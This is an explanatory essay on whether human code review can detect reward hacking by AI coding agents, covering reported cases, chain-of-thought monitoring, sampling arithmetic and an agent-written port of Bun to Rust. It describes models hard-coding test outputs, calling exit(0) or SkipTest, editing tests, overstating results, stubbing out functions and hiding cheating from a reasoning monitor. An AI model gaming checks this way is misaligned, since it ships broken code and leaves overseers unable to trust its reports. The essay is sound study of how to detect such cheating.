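# Human code review when AI agents write most of the code

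## Background: how reading code exposed cheating by coding models

In code review, a second person reads a change to a computer program before the change takes effect. Companies have practised some form of it since the 1970s, mostly to catch mistakes. In 2024 and 2025, reading code also helped to expose cheating by AI models that write software. The models sometimes produced code that passed its checks without doing the job, and some of these cheats were in a few lines that any programmer could read. AI systems can now write changes faster than people read them, and other AI systems do part of the reading, so it is unclear whether people can still catch and correct a model this way.

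Programmers change a program by editing its text files, and a *diff* records the lines they add and remove. On a shared project, the programmer usually submits the diff as a *pull request*, a proposed change that needs approval before anyone merges it into the codebase, the project's shared code. In *human review*, someone other than the author examines the pull request and approves, questions or rejects it. A computer also runs the project's *tests*, short programs that run the code on an input and compare its output with the right answer. A test run produces a count of passes and failures, often within minutes, without anyone having to understand the code.

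A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. An agent asked to fix a bug opens the relevant files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Many agents run on reasoning models, which write out their working before they act. Researchers call that text the chain of thought, and together with the agent's commands and edits it makes up the transcript of a run. A reviewer on an ordinary project sees the diff, which shows the lines of code that changed, but often not the transcript.

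### What review was for before agents

In their much-cited 2013 paper *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied code review among human programmers at Microsoft. They observed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 dealt with logic errors such as a wrong condition, and five with security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects.

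Bacchelli and Bird attributed the gap to the difficulty of understanding a change. To spot a serious fault, a reviewer has to know what the change is for and how the code around it works, and their interviewees called this the hardest part of reviewing. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. When the written description of a change didn't help, reviewers ran the code, sent emails or, 20% to 40% of the time, asked the author in person. Asking is less useful when an agent wrote the change, because the person who submitted it may not know why a given line is there. Bacchelli and Bird's study dates from 2013, but *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) still lists the rationale for a change, and the size of some changes, among reviewers' difficulties.

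So review often missed deep faults even when people wrote all the code. It could catch cheating by models because many of the cheats were shallow enough for a reader to spot without understanding the design of the whole program.

### What a cheat looks like in code

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a check, such as a test suite, without doing what the check is meant to measure. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a survey of cases from this period, describes it as a gap between a goal (what people want from the model) and a proxy (how they score it). Models learn to do this at least partly through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the score depends on passing tests, that includes any trick that passes them. NIST, the US standards institute,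 points out that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions.

Take an invented example. A shop wants a function, a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an answer, to price its deliveries. The price is 4.00 for the first kilogram and 1.50 for each further one. The tests try three parcels, of 1, 3 and 10 kilograms. An agent submits this:

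```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg):
    # values expected by the tests
    if weight_kg == 1:
        return 4.00
    if weight_kg == 3:
        return 7.00
    if weight_kg == 10:
        return 17.50
    # any other weight
    return 0.00
```

All three tests pass, and the test report would look identical for an honest version, which needs one line of arithmetic. A person who reads the diff sees that the function contains no arithmetic, and the comment on the second line even reveals the cheat. The function handles only the three weights used in the tests and charges nothing for any other, so a customer with a 2 kilogram parcel pays nothing instead of 5.50.

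*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them*, from the team behind GSO, a benchmark that scores models on speeding up real programs, makes the general point that tests "verify outcomes, not intent". More tests help somewhat. Developers can give the agent *visible tests*, which it can see and run as it works, and then check its code with *held-out tests*, which it can't. The function above would have failed a held-out test with a 2 kilogram parcel. But somebody has to think of that test first, while a reader can find the problem just by looking at the code.

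How much a reader learns from reading code depends on its *legibility*, which is how well a competent person can tell from the code itself what it does and whether it cheats. The example is about as legible as a cheat can be. The same trick would be hard to find if the comment were gone, the three prices were in a data file, and the pull request touched forty other files.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has names for these tricks. In a passage of its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that Taucher (2025) quotes, *hard-coding* is writing the expected outputs straight into the solution, and *special-casing* is writing a solution too narrow to work in general. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

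### Who noticed the cheating in 2024 and 2025

People found cheating by reading the models' code, but they often knew where to look because of an automated monitor or a suspicious score. In some cases, the model's reasoning revealed more about the cheating than its code did.

One of the earlier cases came from METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own. METR asked models to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model) without changing what the script did. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated* recounts that OpenAI's o1-preview failed a few times, then rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, as though training had taken place.

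Probably the clearest case of a person finding a cheat in published code involves Sakana AI. In February 2025 the company announced an agent that wrote kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on graphics processors, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the agent had exploited a flaw in the checking code, according to *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI. The checker first ran a correct reference program, which left its answer in memory. The cheating kernel did no computation and reused that memory, which already held the right answer. Sakana had missed the flaw, and acknowledged it in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). An outsider could find the cheat only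 because Sakana had released the kernels, and recognizing it takes some knowledge of how graphics processors handle memory.

Anthropic reported a more everyday habit in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from February 2025. After several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly or edited the tests to match its code. It often labelled the special case in a comment. In one evaluation, the model had to speed up a training program and reached a legitimate sevenfold gain. It then kept going, broke some of the tests, and added a block under the heading "SPECIAL HACK" that detected the test's exact settings and filled in fixed numbers. The final version took about 82.5 seconds per iteration, compared with about 20 for the original program, but the model's closing message still described the result as much faster.

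Anyone who opened that file would have seen the problem. But people who tried the model before release did not find the habit, which was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures in agentic work. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic says that monitoring the model's reasoning had caught some of it earlier. Anthropic made partial fixes before launch, but afterward many users of Claude Code, its coding agent, complained publicly that it still cheated on tests.

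*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) described how OpenAI watched for cheating during training. The agent being trained, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, had to add features to a codebase until all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the agent's attempts with a simple instruction to look for hacks. Two cheats spread to nearly every training task. In one, the agent ended the program early with `exit(0)`, so that some tests never ran. In the other, it raised `SkipTest`, a signal that tells the testing software to skip a test.

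Both cheats leave a telltale string in the code, so OpenAI's team could count them afterwards with a plain text search. Even so, GPT-4o caught just 60% of the cheats overall and 40% of the `exit(0)` cases when it saw only the agent's commands and outputs. It caught 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. The cheating was more explicit in the reasoning than in the code. In one transcript, the agent called its own `exit(0)` solution unnatural and observed that the tests might pass anyway.

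A model's chain of thought does not always disclose what the model did. Anthropic put clues to the answers in test questions and scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought on whether it disclosed using them. The average score was 0.30 out of 1 on one question set and 0.19 on another. OpenAI's 95% figure comes from one model and covers two very common cheats.

OpenAI's researchers and the monitor caught `exit(0)` at the same time. The monitor caught `SkipTest` first, but Baker and colleagues think people would probably have found it soon after, because such a widespread cheat shows up even in a small sample. The rarer cheats are better evidence of the monitor's value. It flagged an agent that made a verification function always return true, and another that decompiled a leftover copy of the reference solution. A third wrote a fake local version of pandas, a widely used data library, then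 deleted and stubbed out 19 other files until the tests passed. Staff fixed the flaws in the training tasks that had allowed the two widespread cheats, and the cheating rate dropped at once.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, gives the most detail on how evaluators outside a company caught a model cheating. METR ran o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks for testing autonomous work, and on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where METR counted it in 39 of 128 runs, including all 21 runs of one task. METR thinks the most likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get around, though harder tasks or different tooling may also have played a part.

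On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs. They found cheating in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. HCAST scores can't go above 1, so a successful cheat looks like any other success. There, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs, which people then checked. Both methods raised many false alarms and missed some cheats. On a set of older runs by another model, both methods caught the same two cheats, the AI monitor alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. Because some cheats go undetected, the 0.7% figure may well be too low.

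Cheating was sometimes obvious once a person opened the right file. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel, but its code searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on. A note at the top of the function described the shortcut. METR reports that in other runs, a reader had to know the task and go through the code carefully to tell a clever optimisation from a trick. On the one task where METR told o3 not to cheat, it still cheated in most runs.

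METR needed OpenAI's help to check o3's reasoning. METR wrote a classifier, and OpenAI ran it over 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back 25 examples. Outside reviewers have the code, but they see the chain of thought only if someone shares it.

### What detection needed

For a cheat to end in a correction, four conditions had to hold:

1. The cheat leaves a trace in the code.
2. Someone reads that code.
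3. The reader can judge what it does.
4. The finding reaches the people who train the model.

When all four hold, they create a *correction loop*, in which people notice a fault in a model's behaviour, trace its cause and change the training or the task. Faster output strains some of the four more than others.

Whether cheating leaves a trace depends more on training than on speed. METR was glad that o3 cheated so blatantly, and warned that if developers punish whatever a monitor catches, they also reward cheats that the monitor can't catch. Baker and colleagues tested a version of this. They let an agent edit its own tests but told it not to, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed but failed once they restored the original tests. Then they changed the reward to also penalize any cheating that GPT-4o saw in the agent's reasoning. The agent cheated less, but still at a significant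 rate, and GPT-4o detected almost none of it because the reasoning now looked innocent. The edited tests were still in the code, but GPT-4o missed them because it read only the chain of thought in this experiment. This is a decent argument for reading code even when reasoning is available, though the code may not stay legible. An agent can leave a cheat out of its reasoning more easily than out of the code that carries it out.

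A reviewer can notice suspicious code and still misjudge it. In one case GPT-4o noticed the `exit(0)` but cleared the solution anyway, apparently because the agent had also written some code that worked. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake. If agents' changes are large, or are in files the reviewer has never worked on, the reviewer is in the situation that Bacchelli and Bird's programmers found slowest. And if agents write most of a codebase, few people may know it well.

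In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the people who found the cheats worked for the company that trained the model, so their findings could quickly inform its training. An ordinary reviewer who rejects a bad pull request protects one codebase, but the model stays the same unless someone reports the case. Even when developers do respond, Baker and colleagues warn that fixing only the loopholes a monitor finds may steer the model towards the others. The fixes made in 2025 did not end the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited loopholes in its tasks.

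Agents can multiply the amount of code to review, but a person still reads at about the same pace. `exit(0)` was so common that researchers would have found it in almost any handful of runs, but a reader can go a long time without seeing a cheat that occurs in 0.7% of runs. METR's staff could read whole groups of RE-Bench tasks because there were only 128 runs. Baker and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that monitoring agents by hand was so far the only general strategy against reward hacking, and that it was unlikely to scale as agents' work grew more complex and more people used them.

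## How much code people must read to notice that a model cheats

Whether people can keep up with agents depends on what they want from review. If they want to stop every bad change before it enters the codebase, they have to read nearly all the code. A sample is enough to notice that a model tends to cheat, and its developer can then change the training to correct this.

Reviewers of human code seldom had to worry about deliberate cheating. METR also gives its tasks to people, who have a financial incentive to score well, and it knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. But engineers have long used review to learn which errors recur, as well as to fix them. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described formal code inspections at IBM. Inspection teams looked for errors before testing began and sorted them by type, so that later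 teams knew what to look for.

Modern Analyst's *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice* describes a project that paid separately for sampling and for a full reading. Rolf Götz, a systems engineer, was checking about 100 written descriptions of how a planned system should behave. He sampled about 3% of the pages and had the writers redo their work based on what he found, and defects fell from about 24 a page to 8. Experts then read every page, which reduced defects to five or six a page. The sampling cost €3,800 and the full reading €20,500, not counting the rewriting. Götz advocates the method, and these were documents, not code, so the project is more an illustration than a proof. The sampling also worked because the writers could apply the lesson to the pages nobody had checked, whereas with a model, the developer has to do that.

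### How fast people read code

Fagan planned for inspectors of systems software to cover 125 lines an hour when preparing alone and 150 lines an hour when meeting as a team. He called these rates conservative, and a team at the insurer Aetna covered 539 lines an hour in meetings on a business program. Inspectors found fewer errors after two hours, so Fagan allowed at most two two-hour sessions a day. At 150 lines an hour, a team of about four people can cover 600 lines of systems code a day, not counting preparation.

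Most reviewers now work alone at a screen, much as Cisco's developers did in a study that ended in 2006. Fifty of them reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, which sold the review software and so had a stake in the results, summarised them in CM Crossroads without including the statistics. It advises reading at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

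Other measurements are roughly similar, though. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) reports 100 to 125 lines an hour for formal reviews in its authors' organisations. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured 550 to 685 lines an hour, but that included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to particular parts of the code.

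People who read faster than this don't seem to find more errors per hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects older results, including some by Russell from 1991. Russell's inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750, which works out to about six errors an hour at each speed. Conley, a developer who went through the full Cisco study, noted that the number of defects found per hour was roughly fixed there too. If that holds for cheats, a team that reads twice as fast will nominally review twice as much code in the same time but catch no more cheats.

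The best estimate of how many defects careful reviewers find comes from Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and adjusted for the ability of the developers. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. They were checking their own programs for ordinary mistakes, so this result is only a rough guide to how often a reviewer would recognise an agent's cheating.

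### Coverage

The share of new code that people can read is a simple ratio:

coverage = (reviewers × hours × lines per hour) / lines produced

Ten reviewers who each read 200 lines an hour for two hours a day can read 4,000 lines a day. If their company produces 4,000 lines a day, they can read all of it, but if agents raise output to 40,000 lines, they can read only 10%. The company can hire reviewers or give them more hours, but it can't raise the reading speed much without losing the benefit of reading, and agents have no comparable limit. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand. Their paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

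If the goal is to stop bad changes, the share of changes that people read limits how many they can stop. Reviewers who read 10% of changes can block at most about 10% of the cheats, unless they know which changes to open, and they will miss some of the cheats they read.

### The size of a sample

The arithmetic is much kinder to someone who only wants to know whether a model cheats. Call the share of changes that contain a cheat *f*. A randomly chosen change is honest with probability 1 − f, and *n* random changes are all honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance *d* of seeing at least one cheat is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of changes to read:

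n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

For a cheating rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detection, n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.95) ≈ 44.9, which rounds up to 45 readings. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number in a table for planning how many pieces of work an auditor should ask researchers to explain. Their other entries also fit the formula, such as 17 audits for a 99% chance of catching a failure rate of 25%.

The calculation so far assumes that a reader recognises every cheat. If the reader recognises a cheat only with probability *s*, f × s replaces f, and the chance of recognising at least one cheat in n readings is 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ. Veterinary researchers use this formula to judge whether a disease is absent from a country's cattle, since tests miss some infected animals. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and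 colleagues, 2024) gives it in different symbols. The table shows how many readings are needed for a 90% chance of recognising at least one cheat.

| Cheating rate (f) | Reader recognises every cheat | Reader recognises half | Reader recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 91 | 460 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 | 2,302 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,605 | 23,025 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,051 | 230,258 |

If a model has made 10,000 changes, 100 of them cheats, and reviewers recognise half of the cheats they read, they need to read 460 randomly chosen changes for a 90% chance of recognising at least one cheat. On average, that sample contains 4.6 cheats, and the reviewers recognise 2.3 of them. The remaining 98 or so of the 100 cheats ship. If the average change is 100 lines long, the ten reviewers above can read the sample in about 12 working days. Reading all 10,000 changes would take them 250 working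 days, and they would still miss about 50 cheats.

A second reader for every change would help, but getting the number of missed cheats below ten would take four readers per change, or 40,000 readings. Even four would be enough only if the readers' mistakes were unrelated, which is doubtful because readers are likely to miss the same cheats.

The number of readings needed does not depend on the total number of changes. If the model makes 100,000 changes and still cheats in 1% of them, 460 readings are enough to notice, although about 998 of the 1,000 cheats ship, compared with 98 of 100 when it makes 10,000 changes. This is the main reason to think the correction loop could keep working even if people read a much smaller share of the changes. Once people know about a cheat, they may also be able to find the remaining copies with little effort, as OpenAI did when it searched its agent's code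 for `exit(0)`.

### When the sample misleads

The formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Meletis and colleagues list three that disease surveillance starts from: the test is perfect, every animal is equally likely to be infected, and every animal is equally likely to be tested. They call these assumptions "usually not valid", and the equivalent assumptions about code are no safer to make.

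Cheats are spread unevenly across tasks. METR counted eight in its 1,087 runs of o3 on HCAST. Six were in 18 runs of a group of tasks about hiding data in lists of numbers, and two were in six runs of a file-recovery task. METR found none in the other 1,063. A reader who recognises every cheat must read 312 random runs for a 90% chance of seeing one at the overall rate, but only six at the rate within those two groups. So a reader with a good idea of where to look can read far fewer runs than the formula gives. Meletis and colleagues recommend this kind of risk-based sampling, and Bodkin and colleagues think it becomes important when failures are rare.

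People who run a targeted search learn only about the places they thought to search, so they can't use the result to estimate how often the model cheats overall. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose part of their sample at random, which seems right for code too.

Uneven cheating matters little to a reader who draws at random from all of a model's changes, but reviewers mostly read changes to their own project, which resemble one another. For example, o3 cheated on all 21 runs of METR's LLM Foundry task, so a reader who had seen one run would have learned little from the other 20. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the usual correction, which is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here *b* is the number of changes read per project, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike a project's changes are, from 0 for no more alike than any others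 to 1 for identical. With ten changes per project and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so a reader needs 1,288 changes instead of 460. Reading one change from each of 460 projects would avoid this increase, but few people outside the model's developer or a large code-hosting company could do that.

Finding each kind of cheat takes more reading than finding a single cheat. In the example, one recognised cheat proves that the model sometimes cheats, but developers often repair specific loopholes, and to do that they need to see each kind. Suppose the 1% is made up of 20 different tricks, each in 0.05% of changes. In a large stream of changes, reviewers would need about 9,200 readings to have a 90% chance of recognising a given trick. With the original 460 readings, they would find two or three of the 20.

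Readers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. On one METR task, o3 often looked for leaked answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but said it wasn't clear that the attempt was cheating. On another task, METR couldn't tell whether models that used forbidden operations were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it did not count these cases. Meletis and colleagues can assume that false alarms don't matter because somebody investigates every positive test. Code reviewers also have to investigate every suspicious change, and the formula doesn't include the time this takes.

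The value of s depends on the reader and the cheat, and its average can hide kinds of cheating that readers never recognise. Suppose readers recognise every crude cheat and no subtle ones, and the model produces equal numbers of each. The average is still one half and the formula still gives 460, but readers will find only crude cheats, however many changes they read. If the developer then trains those away, the next sample will look clean while half of the original cheating continues.

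The author's explanation of a change may also affect s. In about 15% of Cisco's reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers had only checked that the code matched the notes. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, since reviewers often argued with the notes. Conley wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines themselves, which the study doesn't report. The question matters more with agents, since an agent can attach a fluent note to every change, including dishonest changes.

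Reviewers also have to tell the developer about the cheats they recognise. If they report only one in ten, the number of readings needed rises from 460 to about 4,600. That may be tolerable for a popular model, because thousands of people read its changes. But each reader may see only one odd change, fix it and move on, so nobody learns that others saw the same thing.

### Rare and severe cheats

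Finding no cheats in a sample of changes doesn't show that the model never cheats. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients has a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a reader who recognises every cheat finds none in 460 changes, the model could still be cheating in up to 0.65% of changes. If the reader recognises only half of cheats, that limit doubles to 1.3%, or 130 cheats in 10,000 changes.

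That may be acceptable for a function that fakes a test result, but not for a change that switches off a password check, where one instance can do serious damage. If one change in 10,000 is of this kind and readers recognise half of those they see, they must read 46,051 changes for a 90% chance of noticing one, and by then the model has probably shipped several. People need to stop every such change, so reading a sample isn't enough. They can still read every change to a small part of the codebase. The ten reviewers above could do this for the login and payment code if its changes came to less than 4,000 lines a day, although they would miss some cheats there too, and an agent can do harm from files that nobody marked as sensitive.

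Developers can run the model as often as they like, which gives them options that reviewers lack. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The behaviours studied include power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry, so it is an open question how well the method would work for cheating in code.

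*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic transcripts of a rare behaviour without sampling huge numbers of ordinary ones. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples until the behaviour appears and then trains the model further on those examples. The benchmark uses behaviours that a text search can recognise, such as profanity or switching language. A text search usually can't recognise a new way of cheating until somebody has read an example and worked out what it does.

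## Practitioners' accounts: vibe coding and very large changes by agents

Developers' own accounts are the most direct way to learn whether people still read what agents write. Developers can describe what they read, what they skip and what they intend to do, but not how often a cheat gets past them, because they don't know about the ones they miss. Several of the best-known accounts also come from employees of companies that sell coding agents.

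### What vibe coding means

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, posted on X about what he called *vibe coding*. He told an AI what to build, accepted its changes without reading the diffs, pasted error messages back in, and let the program grow beyond what he understood. Vibe coding in this strict sense involves no human code review, and Karpathy thought it was fine for throwaway weekend projects.

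People soon used the term more loosely. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) defines it as prompting an AI in ordinary language, judging the result mainly by running it, and prompting again if it fails. The paper surveyed 162 people who said they worked this way. The typical respondent agreed that they carefully test or review AI-generated code before using it, which is nearly the opposite of what Karpathy described.

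Professional work with agents differs from strict vibe coding in that somebody inspects the code. An engineer can let an agent write every line of a change, then review the diff, ask for corrections and take responsibility for the result. Very large changes make the distinction less clear, because an engineer may read only some of the code and rely on tests or AI reviewers for the rest.

### Who checks the code

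Fawzy and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online survey platform, in early 2026. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. All three groups largely agreed that AI-generated code is useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it can look correct while behaving wrongly. Their habits differed more. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, while the only respondents who admitted to never checking were non-developers. Non-developers were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

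The professionals' job title doesn't seem to explain this. Fawzy and colleagues ran a regression that accounted for how long people had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI. Being a professional was no longer a statistically significant predictor of checking, but hours of coding without AI were. Each step up the survey's scale for those hours was associated with about 15% higher odds of checking more often (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%).

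That effect is modest and was measured at only one point in time, and careful people may simply like to keep coding by hand. But if practice does make people check more, agents could reduce checking over time, because programmers who let agents write the code get less practice.

The 45% figure probably overstates how diligent the professionals are. People tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, and "checking" may mean a quick test run. The experience groups are also somewhat unreliable, since 26% of the 96 respondents who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, chose a different group the second time. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forum posts and similar writing, found that skipping checks was the most common practice, at 36%, ahead of careful testing or editing at 29%. This may differ from the survey result because people are franker on blogs than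 in questionnaires, or because skipping checks is more interesting to write about.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools, and neither figure measures how much of the code a person read.

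The shares also don't measure how much code there is to review. If AI writes 80% of a company's code and its engineers still write as much as before, the total has grown fivefold. But if AI has only replaced their typing, reviewers have no more lines to read than before, though they may find the code less familiar. Accounts of particular projects are more useful because they give the size of a change and describe how somebody checked it.

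### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of a very large change by agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software, and used agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many of those mistakes.

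Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

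Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned this discussion into a porting guide, and agents wrote a second file on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for faults, and another applied the fixes. The two reviewers saw the diff but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught some subtle errors, such as code that freed memory that another part of the program was still using. None of the first draft worked. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and moved on to the failing tests.

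The tests were the main check. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, which is not the language of either version, so Sumner could run the same tests on both. On one Linux system they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. He merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running, which guards against the `SkipTest` trick that OpenAI's agent had learned. But the agents could see these tests and kept working until they passed, so passing them all is weaker evidence than passing held-out tests would be.

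#### How much Sumner could have read

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and reading their output for problems. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions, and read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. He doesn't say how much, but reading speed limits how much he could have read in that time.

Reviewing the whole change at 200 lines an hour, the rate of Kemerer and Paulk's careful reviewers, would take about 5,050 hours. One person reading for two hours a day would need around ten years, and ten people would need about a year. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so it took nine seconds to write what a careful reviewer reads in an hour. In 11 days at two hours a day, Sumner could have read 4,400 lines at that careful rate, or 0.4% of the change. Even at 500 lines an hour for 12 hours a day,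 which is far beyond what Smart Bear advises, he would have covered less than 7%.

Even a sample that small could reveal a recurring cheat. A reader who recognises every cheat has a 90% chance of seeing one that occurs in 5% of changes after reading 45 changes chosen at random. Splitting 4,400 lines into changes of 100 lines gives 44.

When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they began to *stub out* the functions that had errors, replacing the real code with empty placeholders. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner treats this as a misreading of his instruction, but it fits the definition of reward hacking because the code passes the compiler's check without doing its job. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to defend it, and he reports that the agents stopped doing this a few hours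 later.

An agent could obey that rule by leaving out the comment and keeping the workaround, much as OpenAI's agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The tests would have caught most empty functions in Bun, since a function that does nothing usually breaks something, but at least one placeholder got through.

#### The faults that appeared later

By July 2026 Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. One came from the surviving placeholder. An agent had set the size of an internal list to 64, where the original allowed up to 2,048, and added a comment calling this a stand-in until a later phase of the work. The change cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit and crashed. No test had come close to the limit, but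 a person who read that line and its comment would have had a good chance of spotting the problem.

Reading would have helped less with another of the 19. An assertion is a line of code that checks, during development, that something is true. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to a list that the program needed later. In Rust, the agent used a form of assertion that is left out of the released version of a program, so the released version didn't add the file. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so someone comparing them side by side, as Sumner did, could easily approve the change unless they remembered this difference between the languages.

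Sumner says most of the 19 regressions were of this second sort, where the code looks the same but means something different. None of the four he describes in detail looks like deliberate cheating. The 19 include only the regressions that somebody found.

Real use since then has been closer to a held-out test. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June 17, 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company that hosts software for other developers, had memory leaks and lost database connections with the old version, and says the new one handled the same situations perfectly. Sumner also lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. This is good evidence that the port works, but weaker evidence that it has no hidden problems, since users notice crashes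 and slow programs but seldom notice a security check that does less than it should.

Later bug counts are weak evidence of how many bugs the agents introduced, because Bun already had plenty before the port. The project patched 36 security issues in the week of the merge, according to the changelog *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). The port reached ordinary users on August 20 in *Bun 1.4* (2026), and *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues two weeks later.

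A port is also about the best case for merging code that nobody has fully read. The old program shows what the new one should do, and Bun had a huge set of tests that didn't depend on the programming language. A team that asks agents for a new feature has neither. Sumner's project isn't the only large port, though. Anthropic says individual developers at the company ported ten code packages, each of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a single month.

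### Fixing the agent's context instead of the code

Sumner's rule for the port was to respond to problems by fixing the process that generated the code rather than the code itself. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, includes this idea in his general account of how programmers adopt AI. In his steps, programmers move from reading code to fixing the agent's context, which is the instructions and other information it works from. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, the programmer changes the instructions to prevent it. Researchers at OpenAI have also said that they barely look at raw code.

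Cherny and the OpenAI researchers work for companies that build these models, so their habits may not be typical of programmers elsewhere. But their habits matter more for the correction loop than most programmers' habits do, because they work where the models are trained.

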